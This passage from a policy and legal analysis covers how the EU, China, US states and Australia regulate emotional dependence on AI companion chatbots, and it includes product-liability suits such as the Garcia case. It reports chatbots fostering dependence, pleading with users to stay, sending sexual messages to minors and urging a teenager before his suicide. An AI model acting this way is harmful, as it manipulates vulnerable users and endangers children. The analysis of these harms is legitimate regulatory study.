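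*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, shows a similar mismatch. In tests, Replika had strong guardrails but fostered dependency. A regulator who checked only the guardrails would have rated it well. BEUC concludes that such harms, especially psychological ones, do not fit easily into existing ways of enforcing the law.

Companies can also bring per-output methods into enforcement through the evidence they offer. The Commission encourages providers to follow industry standards as one way to avoid breaking Article 5(1)(a), and the industry's usual safety test scores individual replies. OpenAI, for example, could cite its model's high score on test prompts about emotional reliance. If authorities accept such scores as sufficient, they will be judging individual replies under a law that applies to systems.

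Divided supervision adds to the problem. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has supervised AI systems that are part of designated services and systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities usually still supervise companion apps that run on another company's model. A policy brief by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, reports that several companion apps offered in the EU and the UK disregarded local law in favour of legal frameworks from elsewhere. National authorities may therefore have to address much more basic failings first.

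For ChatGPT, the Commission will start with the DSA risk assessment. This makes sense because Article 34 requires OpenAI to look for harm before anyone has proved it. But the Commission can use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If OpenAI's assessment showed that a feature was making some users dependent, the Commission could demand changes under the DSA but could not use the assessment in an AI Act case without OpenAI's consent.

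Neither law is mainly meant to compensate people. Lagodinsky (a member of the European Parliament) and Vogelezang criticize the AI Act for assuming that compliance will prevent harm, and they object to the Commission's withdrawal of its proposed directive on AI liability. An injured user may still have a claim under national law or the EU's Product Liability Directive, but a fine under the AI Act would not pay for the man's treatment.

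Much will depend on what the Commission accepts as a proper risk assessment in 2027. Independent auditors will also have to check OpenAI's compliance with the DSA. They could accept test scores for individual replies as evidence about mental well-being, or ask what happened to people who used ChatGPT for six months.

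## Rules aimed at features that build attachment

An auditor who asks that question is looking for harm after a chatbot has reached its users. Legislators can act earlier by restricting the features that make people attached. Features are easier to inspect than relationships. Without reading anyone's private chats, an official can open an app and see whether it sends messages at bedtime or keeps notes on the user. The European Commission has already tried this with social media. Galissaire (2026) recounts in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the DSA over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system, none of which depends on what a particular video shows.

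### What Article 14 would require

The EU KIDS Act would extend this approach to chatbots. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, dated 17 September 2026, is not yet law and still needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). The Commission took public comments until 26 November and will summarise them for the Parliament and the member states.

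Article 14 deals with AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access, though most of the publicity concerned age limits for social media. Roeingh points out that the distinction between the two categories hardly matters, because the same duties apply to both. A company therefore couldn't avoid those duties by calling its product an assistant.

Article 14(1)(a) requires providers to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". An authority would need to show only that the product simulates a relationship in a way likely to create dependence. Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, by contrast, it would have to find a manipulative technique and trace a child's decisions back to it.

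Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the rule more broadly. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, she said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. Roeingh reads the text as covering the design choices that turn companionship into dependency, not companionship itself. A company probably couldn't offer 15-year-olds a companion at all under Virkkunen's description, but under Roeingh's reading it could if it avoided those design choices.

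Providers would also have to assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards. Monitoring is more likely to catch harm that builds up slowly, but micro and small enterprises are exempt from it. In EU law, a small enterprise can have up to 49 employees, which is enough to run a companion app with a very large number of users. The exemption spares start-ups some paperwork, but children can become just as attached to a small company's product as to a large one's.

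Article 14 also covers chatbots inside other services. Companies that include one in a social network, video platform or game may not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and they must make opting out easy. This could affect many younger children. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds. Among those aged 11 and 12, 23% said they regularly used AI embedded in social media, compared with 16% for AI companions. Most of these services have a minimum age of 13.

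The KIDS Act would generally bar children under 13 from holding social media accounts, but it would let parents enable and control their access to chatbots through parental tools. Galissaire doubts that parents are ready for this, since only 32% of those surveyed felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of AI. Parents also underestimate that use. By their estimates, 26% of French 11- and 12-year-olds used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but 40% of the children said they did.

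Industry would prefer a different emphasis. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* recommends age-appropriate experiences, policies for under-18s and parental controls, but its proposal on manipulation concerns "manipulative and deceptive AI outputs". This may be only a choice of words, but if legislators adopted it, a company could cite harmless individual replies as proof of compliance. The law would again fail to cover a companion whose replies are harmful only when taken together.

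### The memory problem

Under Article 14(1)(b), a chatbot may not by default use information from a minor's earlier interactions, or analysis of those interactions, in later conversations. According to Recital 32, the reason is that persistent memory allows a system to accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

A chatbot that forgets earlier conversations will miss any warnings they contained. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Tuesday night that she wants to die. On Wednesday she opens a new chat, sounds calm, and asks for help with a letter telling her sister how much she loves her. A chatbot with no memory of Tuesday would probably help, and might praise the idea, while anyone who knew about Tuesday would first ask how she was.

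The Commission's solution is an exception that allows reuse where necessary for safety, and Tuesday's disclosure clearly qualifies. But a company can't keep only the dangerous parts of a child's conversations without checking all of them, so software would have to scan every chat and select what to save. The exception wouldn't help a child whose warning the software missed, as OpenAI's filter allegedly missed Adam Raine's last photograph.

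The exception also has to be narrow, or it will undo the rule. Almost anything about a child might matter to their safety one day, including quarrels, fears and who their friends are. A companion that remembered all this would keep most of the memories that make it feel close. OpenAI's short-lived safety summaries are a more limited approach. The chatbot also doesn't have to mention what it remembers. On Wednesday it could respond more carefully without adding "I was worried about you all day", which would give the girl another reason to feel attached because of what she had disclosed.

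Slower harms fit the exception less well. If the same girl gradually stops seeing her friends, the change may be visible only across several weeks of chats. A note about it is "necessary for safety" only if dependence counts as a safety matter. If it doesn't, the chatbot has to treat her in the tenth week as it did in the first, and the limit on memory makes the rule against dependence harder to follow.

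A company could partly avoid this conflict by keeping its monitoring separate from the companion. Article 14(1)(b) concerns what the chatbot uses in later conversations, so analysts could apparently study old chats, subject to data protection law, and then change the product for everyone. They could find out that a feature was isolating children without giving the companion any memory of this child. But the company would have to rely on the safety exception to change how the companion behaves towards her in particular.

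There are also ways around the rule. The words "by default" suggest that somebody could switch memory on, and the protection would be weak if a child could do this alone. A child could also stay in one chat for months, and a company could build its app around a single endless conversation that never becomes a "previous" one. An authority might treat each evening as a new interaction, but legislators could settle the point now by defining when a conversation ends.

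Even a rule without loopholes might not reduce attachment much, because stored memory made little difference in the trials with adults. For now, the limit is easier to defend as protection for children's privacy than as a remedy for dependence.

### Adults and the Digital Fairness Act

The KIDS Act would unintentionally protect some adults. Galissaire explains that its design duties apply unless the provider has established through age assurance that the user is over 18, so an adult who declines to prove their age would seem to get the version made for children. Some lonely adults might be better off with that version, but a widower who wants his AI companion to remember his wife's name would have to give up some privacy to prove his age.

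On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, with rules on manipulative interfaces and addictive design. As consumer law, it is meant to protect adults as well as children. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, which are the parts that create duties. The DSA mentions behavioural addictions only in a recital.

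Adults could gain most where existing laws are weakest, because EU consumer law normally applies to any business that sells to consumers, whatever its size. A rule on addictive design could cover the small companion app used by the man who withdrew from his friends after his divorce, and he would not first have to be classified as vulnerable.

A rule on interfaces is less certain to cover the conversation itself. Manipulative interfaces typically hide the "cancel" button or use a countdown to hurry the buyer. An AI companion can do this too, but it can also say "please don't go yet" when the user tries to leave. If the rule covered only buttons and menus, a company could remove the pressure from the screen design and leave it in the dialogue.

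There is a good argument that interface rules should cover a chatbot's replies as well as its layout. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, including apps, and a chatbot's user operates the product mainly by talking to it. A plea to stay can make it harder to leave, as a hidden exit button does. But a reply is also speech that the model composes for one person, and a court used to judging fixed layouts might treat it as content. Legislators could prevent this by stating that an interface includes what an automated system says to keep someone using it or paying for it.

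Critics of the Digital Fairness Act object that it leaves users to limit the harm themselves. This is a serious problem for emotional dependence in particular, because a dependent person by definition finds it hard to cut down. Someone who can't stop talking to a companion at night is unlikely to switch off its evening messages in the settings. The companion users Eom and colleagues interviewed were already doing most of the work of limiting harm. Galissaire makes a similar point about parental controls, arguing that the companies that design the systems should keep the main responsibility.

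A law that left users no choice would override the many people who prefer a flattering chatbot, and adults are entitled to preferences that regulators dislike. A reasonable compromise would be to start with the less binding version, which keeps evening messages and pleas to stay off unless an adult asks for them. This would protect people who never open the settings and let others choose. Companies would lose some revenue, since dependent customers are less likely to leave and they reveal intimate details that are valuable to advertisers. Companies are therefore unlikely to choose these defaults unless a law requires it.

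### China's measures on human-like services

China has gone further than the EU in making companies respond to the state of each user. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft interim measures on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and to intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Services had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They also had to let users leave easily, so a companion chatbot could not plead with them to stay.

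The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026 and kept the draft's duties on both dependence and usage time. They changed the scope to cover services that offer sustained emotional interaction and leave out tools that do not, such as customer service bots and work assistants. For minors, the draft had relied largely on a guardian's consent to emotional companionship, but the final measures prohibit virtual partners and virtual relatives. This is close to Virkkunen's description of the KIDS Act and stricter than the Act's text.

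The two-hour reminder is simple to check, but session length determines who gets it. It reaches someone who plays an interactive story all Sunday afternoon but never someone who talks to a companion for 20 minutes every night and no longer confides in anyone else. Several American states also require timed reminders, which have the same weakness.

Under the duty to assess dependence, a provider could identify the second person because it can look at what has happened to a user over months. Under the KIDS Act, a provider has to judge in advance which features are likely to cause dependence. The Chinese approach requires less foresight but much more surveillance, because a company has to analyse the emotional lives of all its users to find the few who need help. The Chinese authorities also have broad powers to demand data. An EU company that followed China's approach would have to reconcile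 it with the KIDS Act's limits on reusing what children say.

### Predicting dependence from a feature

The EU's approach works only if a provider can tell before release what a feature will do. For some features, a provider can see the risk without a trial. A companion that acts hurt when a child says goodnight, for example, pressures the child to stay. A regulator could reasonably ban this behavior as a precaution, along with a companion's claims to be irreplaceable, because a companion can comfort a child without either.

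Warmth is much harder to regulate. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so a provider that toned down a very warm companion might make it more attractive and more likely to create dependence. Reliance also depended on the topic of conversation, which no feature determines. For example, a child can bring up their parents' divorce while asking for help with algebra.

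The French survey gives some support to treating companions as a distinct risk. Among teenagers who used AI companions, 59% said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% of those who used general-purpose AI. But the figure for AI embedded in social media was 57%, so a persona may matter no more than being in an app that people already open throughout the day. Half of regular companion users also reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all the teenagers surveyed. Galissaire warns that the finding about time is not evidence of addiction and that unhappy teenagers may be more likely to turn to companions.

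The rule's reach also depends on how "likely" is read. If a feature has to make dependence probable for each child who uses it, hardly any feature would qualify. Even the mild warning pattern that Kirk and colleagues linked to warm versions affected only a few extra people in every hundred. If it is enough that some children will foreseeably become dependent, the rule covers far more. Suppose an app has 200,000 users under 18 and a feature makes one in 200 of them dependent. That feature harms 1,000 children, even though the risk to any particular child is very low. The wider reading suits the purpose of the KIDS Act better, but it would need a minimum rate, since almost any popular product will have a few dependent users.

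A provider could measure such a rate in a trial, but the trial would have to be large. Let p₁ be the share of children who become dependent without the feature and p₂ the share who do with it. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

children. If the feature raises the share from 1% to 1.5%, which is one extra child in 200, n is about 7,700. The provider would need more than 15,000 children, about half of them using a feature that it suspected of causing dependence, for long enough that dependence could develop. No ethics board is likely to approve that.

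Assessment before release will therefore have to rely on weaker evidence, such as simulated users, short tests and research on adults. This evidence can rule out the worst designs. For other designs, a provider would do better to release the feature gradually, compare children who have it with those who don't yet, and withdraw it at the first signs of trouble. Exempting small companies from monitoring is then a more serious problem than it first appears, because monitoring would have to provide most of the evidence that assessment before release can't.

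Companies would also judge their own products. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports bringing companions and general chatbots under one set of rules, but calls for protections that are clearly defined, independently verified and enforceable. Independent checks would matter most for the standard "likely to create emotional dependencies", because a company that earns money from attachment has an incentive to conclude that dependence is unlikely.

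### Behaviour that comes from training

Autoplay is a feature that engineers add and can remove, but a chatbot's affection often cannot be switched off in the same way. Language models can learn to be agreeable and empathic because the people who rate their answers during training prefer them that way. Roeingh notes that a bot can feel like a friend without calling itself one, and that Article 14 does not expressly address model training. The article may therefore address the risk but not its cause.

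Article 14 of the KIDS Act covers "system behaviours" as well as design features, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A provider whose chatbot tells a child that nobody else understands them could be in breach even if no one programmed it to say so. The Commission already interprets the AI Act's rules on manipulation this way. The KIDS Act can therefore apply to trained behaviour because of its effects, without prescribing how companies train their models.

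This works well for a company such as OpenAI, which can change the model it trains. But many companion apps run on a model that another company trained. Their owners can instruct the model to be less affectionate, but the instruction may have less effect as a conversation grows longer. And when the model's maker releases a warmer version, an app can become more likely to create dependence even though its owner has changed nothing. This is a realistic worry because Kirk and colleagues found a trend towards warmer models.

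Under the KIDS Act, the authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise chatbots. For an app that runs on another company's model, this would usually be a national authority, which could order the app's owner to add a filter, rewrite the instructions or switch to a different model. Relationship-seeking behaviour could still reappear in the next app built on the original model unless Article 14 also required the model's maker to test for it.

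## US state chatbot laws and Australia's safety code

American states have moved faster than the EU. The KIDS Act is still a proposal, but twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. More may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

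The twelve laws are similar, but different things trigger the duties they impose. A company may have to act because of what one reply contains, because a user mentions suicide, because three hours have passed or because warning signs recur. In Connecticut, the duties depend instead on what the product could do.

### Single replies and single moments

The rules on sexual content for minors apply to individual replies. Colorado's act requires companies to take "technically feasible measures" to stop their chatbots from producing such content for users they know are minors, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

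Juliana Peralta, from Colorado, started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide in November 2023. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the logs on her phone showed Character.AI chatbots starting sexual conversations, although she had asked them to stop. A filter that checks each reply separately could have caught those messages. Her mother, who later worked with Colorado lawmakers, believes that shame over the messages led to the mental health problems Juliana later confided to another chatbot. If so, blocking the messages might have prevented some of what followed.

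All twelve laws also require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Most make this a condition of operating. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, California's 2025 law, SB 243, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator maintains a protocol on suicide and self-harm content. Several states also require the protocol to cover eating disorders, violence to others or severe emotional crises. These duties protect adults as well as children, and operators can often meet them with a classifier that reads a single message. But someone who grows isolated without mentioning these problems never triggers a referral.

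### What repeated notices can achieve

All of the laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. California requires similar notices for children, but requires them for adults only if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Washington also requires companies to prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human, whatever the user's age.

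Colorado's attorney general has proposed detailed rules, although the chatbot act did not require any. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that companies needed to know what to put in their annual reports. The Colorado Department of Law issued the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in August and a revised draft on 6 October.

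Under the August draft, adults would see a notice at their first interaction each day, every three hours during continuous use and whenever they ask. Continuous use can include pauses and span several chats or characters, so opening a new chat would not reset the three-hour period. Minors would see a permanent notice in type at least as large as any other text on the screen.

The woman in the earlier example, who received 2,000 sympathetic replies over ten weeks, would therefore also see at least 70 notices. They would probably change little, because she already knows that her companion is a program. The case for notices rests on the "Eliza effect", named after a simple 1960s chatbot that people responded to as if it were a person. A reminder would help if people became attached because they forgot what they were talking to, but Fraser and colleagues point out that users can feel strongly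 about a chatbot while knowing that it is not conscious. Some deliberately let themselves treat it as human because the conversation means more to them that way. The companion users whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had been reminding themselves for months or years that they were talking to a program.

Fraser and colleagues still support notices because they cost little and may help some people. Those people might include young children and anyone who has started to believe that the software is alive. The argument draws on research into how people respond to machines, not on a trial comparing users who saw notices with users who didn't, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Notices might also hurt people who use a companion because they have no one else, by reminding them of that every day.

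A notice would be more useful if it included something the user might not know, such as "You spent 14 hours with this companion this week, up from three in January." Adults could then decide for themselves what to do. The company would have to record how long people use the product, but not analyse what they say.

### Repeated warnings

Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, operators must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide on "additional intervention" for a user who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources.

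Colorado's August draft counts signs that "recur throughout a user's interactions" and signs of heightened risk on a validated measure such as the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. If the Raine family's figures are right, more than 20 flags a week would easily meet this definition, and a company that only repeated a crisis line's number would probably be in breach. The draft leaves the next step to the company, but suggests that its annual report explain when a human reviews the case and when the company contacts emergency services.

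The draft switches memory off by default for minors but lets companies keep data for the minimum period that a safety obligation requires. This exception, like the similar one in the KIDS Act, would justify keeping a note about suicidal remarks more easily than one about lost friends, because the escalation duties do not cover dependence. The pattern-based duties in these three states would therefore have helped in a case like Adam Raine's but would do little for someone whose AI companion slowly replaces other people.

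### Connecticut's test of the product

Most states require companies to take measures against certain outputs. Connecticut forbids them to offer minors a companion chatbot at all if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the bill would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm.

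A test of capability has a real advantage, because the state does not have to wait for a child to be hurt. The difficulty is that a language model can produce almost any text. Suppose each reply to a child has a small chance p of being one of the forbidden kind, and the child receives n replies. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such reply is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100,000 and n is 2,000, about 2% of children would see at least one forbidden reply, or about 1,000 children out of 50,000. A company with that many child users can foresee that its chatbot "is capable of" the behaviour even though its filter works 99.999% of the time. Connecticut will have to decide how rare such replies must be, or companies may stop serving minors.

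Connecticut's test applies to a product, but it still depends on a list of harmful interactions. The list is broader than those in other states and includes offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. A companion chatbot that could never produce anything on the list might still displace a child's friends through months of pleasant conversation.

### Clauses on dependence and engagement

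Most of the laws also address relational harm more directly. Tobey and colleagues find that they generally require "reasonable measures" to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency in minors. Discouraging a child from asking adults for help is one example of the conduct these measures are meant to prevent. The laws also restrict rewards that keep children using the product.

Some legislators tried to go further. Washington's bill, as proposed, would have banned "manipulative engagement techniques" that "prolong an emotional relationship with the user", according to Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026). An authority could hardly apply those words without looking at how a relationship developed. An earlier version of California's SB 243 prohibited operators from using a chatbot to boost engagement, according to Axios' *California AI bill advances as moratorium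 looms* (2025). When the bill reached the governor, CalMatters (2025) listed its main requirements as monitoring for suicidal thoughts, notices, limits on sexual content and reminders for children to take breaks.

Colorado's clause on emotional dependence shows how easily such a rule can end up regulating individual replies. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from composing "a response that simulates emotional dependence" or isolation from people who could help the child. The word "simulates" narrows the clause further. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that acts as if it needs the child ("I'm lost without you"), but not the child's own dependence on the chatbot. The August draft of the rules has "simulates" in one place and "stimulates" a few lines later. "Stimulates" would make the clause cover effects on the child, which is surely closer to what legislators wanted.

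The draft lists behaviours that companies should test for:

- suggesting that the user is talking to a human;
- claiming to be in a romance between a minor and an adult;
- encouraging a child to withdraw from parents or trusted adults;
- encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret;
- presenting itself as the child's main or only real relationship; and
- using guilt, loneliness or distress to keep the child talking.

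All six are worth preventing, and each can appear in a single reply, so companies could again cite scores on individual test prompts as evidence of compliance. A good score before release would not be enough, because the department would also consider whether safeguards still worked after updates and whether the company monitored for and fixed problems.

The draft describes relational design best in its section on exemptions. To decide whether a service is "designed to encourage emotionally dependent interaction", the department would look for features that increase emotional intensity across sessions or create loops that bring users back for reassurance. This explains well how harm can build up over many harmless replies. The test helps determine which services can claim an exemption from the act, but it does not require covered services to remove those features.

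The engagement clause is also narrow. Colorado prohibits giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, and the draft's examples include badges, leaderboards and login streaks. A companion that is affectionate on some evenings and distant on others also rewards the user unpredictably, but a court might not consider a kind sentence "similar" to a point, and the company may never have intended the pattern.

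Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents who want the state to strengthen its law object that phrases such as "reasonable measures" leave too much to the companies. The draft partly addresses this objection for sexual content. In judging what is "technically feasible", the department would consider whether the company could have substantially redesigned the service or chosen not to release it, so lacking a good filter would not be an excuse. The factors for dependence are less strict. They concern testing, monitoring and repair, and a company could do all of these conscientiously while some children still became dependent.

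### Protection that mostly ends at 18

The New York and Rhode Island laws impose no special duties towards minors, and in the other ten states the clauses on dependence and engagement generally protect only minors. If the divorced man who stopped seeing his friends lived in Denver, under Colorado's act he would receive notices that his companion is AI and, if he mentioned suicide, a referral. An adult who had tried and failed to cut down would receive the same.

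Even children may go unprotected if the company doesn't know their age. Hawaii's disclosure duties towards minors require "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Some safety advocates argue that a company could therefore ignore strong hints that a user is a child, especially when the user has no account. Colorado and Georgia require companies to estimate age, but Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. A company offering an affectionate companion without such features might have little duty to find out whether its users are children, although it must prevent their dependence if they are.

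California added more duties in September 2026, when Newsom signed several bills on children's internet use, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The state's new requirements for companion chatbots available to children include documented risk assessments, age assurance and default settings that only a parent can change, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. A risk assessment could cover months of use, which a rule about individual replies cannot, but these requirements again protect only children.

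### Which chatbots the laws cover

Many of the most serious known cases involve general assistants, so it matters whether a law on "companions" covers ChatGPT. That can depend on how the law words its exclusions. New York excludes tools "primarily designed and marketed for" efficiency, research or technical assistance, while California excludes systems "used only for" such purposes. Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, which people also use for other things, but that New York's may not. Because companies write their own marketing, a test based on it also gives them some control over whether the law applies to them.

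Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska avoid much of this problem by covering systems that simulate human conversation, whether or not they sustain a relationship. Colorado's official summary adds the word "primarily", so the maker of an assistant could argue that its product primarily answers questions. Colorado's exemption for business tools is unlikely to cover a consumer assistant, because the draft rules consider whether any consumer can use the interface.

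Companies have helped write some of these definitions. NPR reports that legislators drafted many state bills with heavy input from the technology industry, and that some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots. Several of the bills follow SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry. Even if SB 243 itself covers ChatGPT, a state can copy most of its text and change the exception, so that the law regulates small companion apps but not the products that most people, including most lonely people, already have on their phones.

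### Who enforces the laws, and what companies report

In California, people who suffer harm can sue for damages. Oregon's bill, as passed by the legislature, lets individuals sue for statutory damages, according to Truyo's *AI is typing regulators are replying* (2026). Statutory damages are amounts fixed by law, which would suit relational harm because lost friendships are hard to price. Colorado relies on its attorney general and its consumer protection law. An earlier version of the Colorado General Assembly's bill set a penalty of $1,000 per violation. That approach suits forbidden replies better than a single harm spread over 2,000 permitted ones. Attorneys general can also use existing law, and Kentucky's was the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

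Colorado says it will focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the new rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that this promise is not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Chamber's concern about certainty is fair, since the rules still take effect on 1 January 2027. But the enforcement policy also leaves users less protected, because a feature that slowly makes people dependent is rarely egregious on any one day and often unintended. The first cases will therefore probably concern shocking replies.

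Some states also require annual reports. California's operators must tell the Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made. Colorado's August draft would add the total number of conversations and the share of referrals that went to users who were actually at risk. These figures would measure how accurate the detection is, but not how many people are at risk. A thousand referrals could come from 1,000 people with one crisis each or 50 people with 20 each. If companies also reported how many different users they referred, the attorney general could tell these cases apart without identifying anyone.

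Colorado's draft comes closest to addressing cumulative harm in another part of the report, where companies would have to describe how their safeguards for minors "account for risks that accumulate over time through continuous interaction". This would at least oblige someone at each company to think about these risks. However, the draft requires only a general description, which a company could provide without measuring what had happened to any child.

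Federal law has not displaced these statutes. Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but according to NPR, the US still had no federal law governing AI systems in September 2026. Companies may still challenge some duties on free speech grounds, and Colorado's act rules out content moderation that would violate the US Constitution.

### Australia's code

Australia's Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code focuses on harmful content. It applies to services that can generate or give access to restricted material, including pornography sites and file storage as well as chatbots. Industry drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approves and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

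Under Australia's safety code, a chatbot provider must assess the risk that its system will produce material such as sexually explicit content, self-harm content or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether these measures work. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and safeguards that make such output less likely. The code judges a whole system by the outputs it might produce, much as Connecticut does. A companion that never produced restricted content could count as low-risk no matter how dependent its users became.

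Australia's code is much stronger on accountability. Qualified staff must carry out a written risk assessment and be able to justify their method. Providers must also take complaints from users, refer appropriate ones to the regulator, employ trust and safety staff and report on compliance every year. Complaints could be especially useful for relational harm, because a user or parent may notice a change that no single reply reveals. Under the American laws that rely on private lawsuits, such information usually emerges only after someone has been hurt and can afford to sue.

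The code also covers platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must require their customers to follow it. This partly addresses the problem of companion apps that run on another company's model, because a platform can refuse to supply an app that breaks the rules. However, those rules concern restricted content, not excessive warmth.

Fraser and colleagues consider the code the most balanced of the approaches they compare and a promising model for other countries. One of them holds an honorary advisory position with the eSafety Commissioner, which the paper discloses. They praise how the code works more than the range of harms it covers, and they want it to do more about relational harms. The commissioner could tell providers to assess emotional dependence without rewriting the code, because their risk assessments must already consider design features and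 any future guidance from the regulator.

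## Product liability and consumer protection suits

A company that follows every chatbot law can still face a lawsuit. Product liability law requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the injuries it causes, even if no legislator foresaw them. Consumer protection law lets customers, and often the state, sue over misleading claims. Families and attorneys general have sued Character.AI and OpenAI under both kinds of law.

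### What makes a design defective

Plaintiffs in chatbot suits usually allege a design defect, meaning that the product is unreasonably dangerous as designed, or a failure to warn, meaning that the company didn't tell users about a risk they couldn't easily see. They seldom allege a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in a bottle, because users of a given version all get the same model, and it works much as the company built it.

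American courts judge designs in two main ways. Some ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others compare it with a safer version that the company could have sold. If R is the harm that the safer version would prevent, C its extra cost and U the usefulness that customers would lose, the original design is defective when

R > C + U

Juries don't put numbers into a formula like this, but it shows what the two sides argue about. California, where families have filed many of the suits against OpenAI, lets plaintiffs use either test. If a plaintiff there shows that the design caused an injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

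Suppose the divorced man from the earlier example sued over a companion that was warm when he stayed in and cold when he went out. A filter would find no reply to block. A jury could compare his companion with one whose warmth didn't depend on whether he stayed in. That design would cost little to build and take nothing useful away. His case would be much weaker if the companion had simply been kind to everyone, because U would then include the comfort it gave to thousands of other customers.

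A lawsuit can also uncover evidence that no transcript contains. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, so a company that had tested whether a feature kept users away from their friends would normally have to produce the results.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on a chatbot as a product came on 20 May 2025, when the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI's maker go ahead. Garcia sued after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide at 14. The defendants were the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's model and rehired the founders. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim, so the facts in the order are Garcia's account, not the court's findings.

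Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within a couple of months he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit the school basketball team. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a day without the character modelled on Daenerys Targaryen. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. In February 2024 his parents took his phone away. Five days later he found it and told the character that he would come home to her. The character urged him to come as soon as possible, and he died that day.

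Those last replies would look like affection if a filter checked them alone. Their meaning changes when they are read with the earlier chats, in which Sewell wrote that he would keep living and keep trying to get back to her. Other replies in the case are recognizably harmful without that history. Characters took part in sexual scenes with a 14-year-old, and one asked him not to take an interest in other women. Garcia's case therefore combines a relational harm with replies that a per-output filter should have caught.

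The company argued that its app was a service, not a product. This argument had some support, because American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. They had rejected product claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* books and over a video game that had allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had allowed a product claim that concerned how an app worked rather than any idea in it. The plaintiff in that case said that Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver who hit them.

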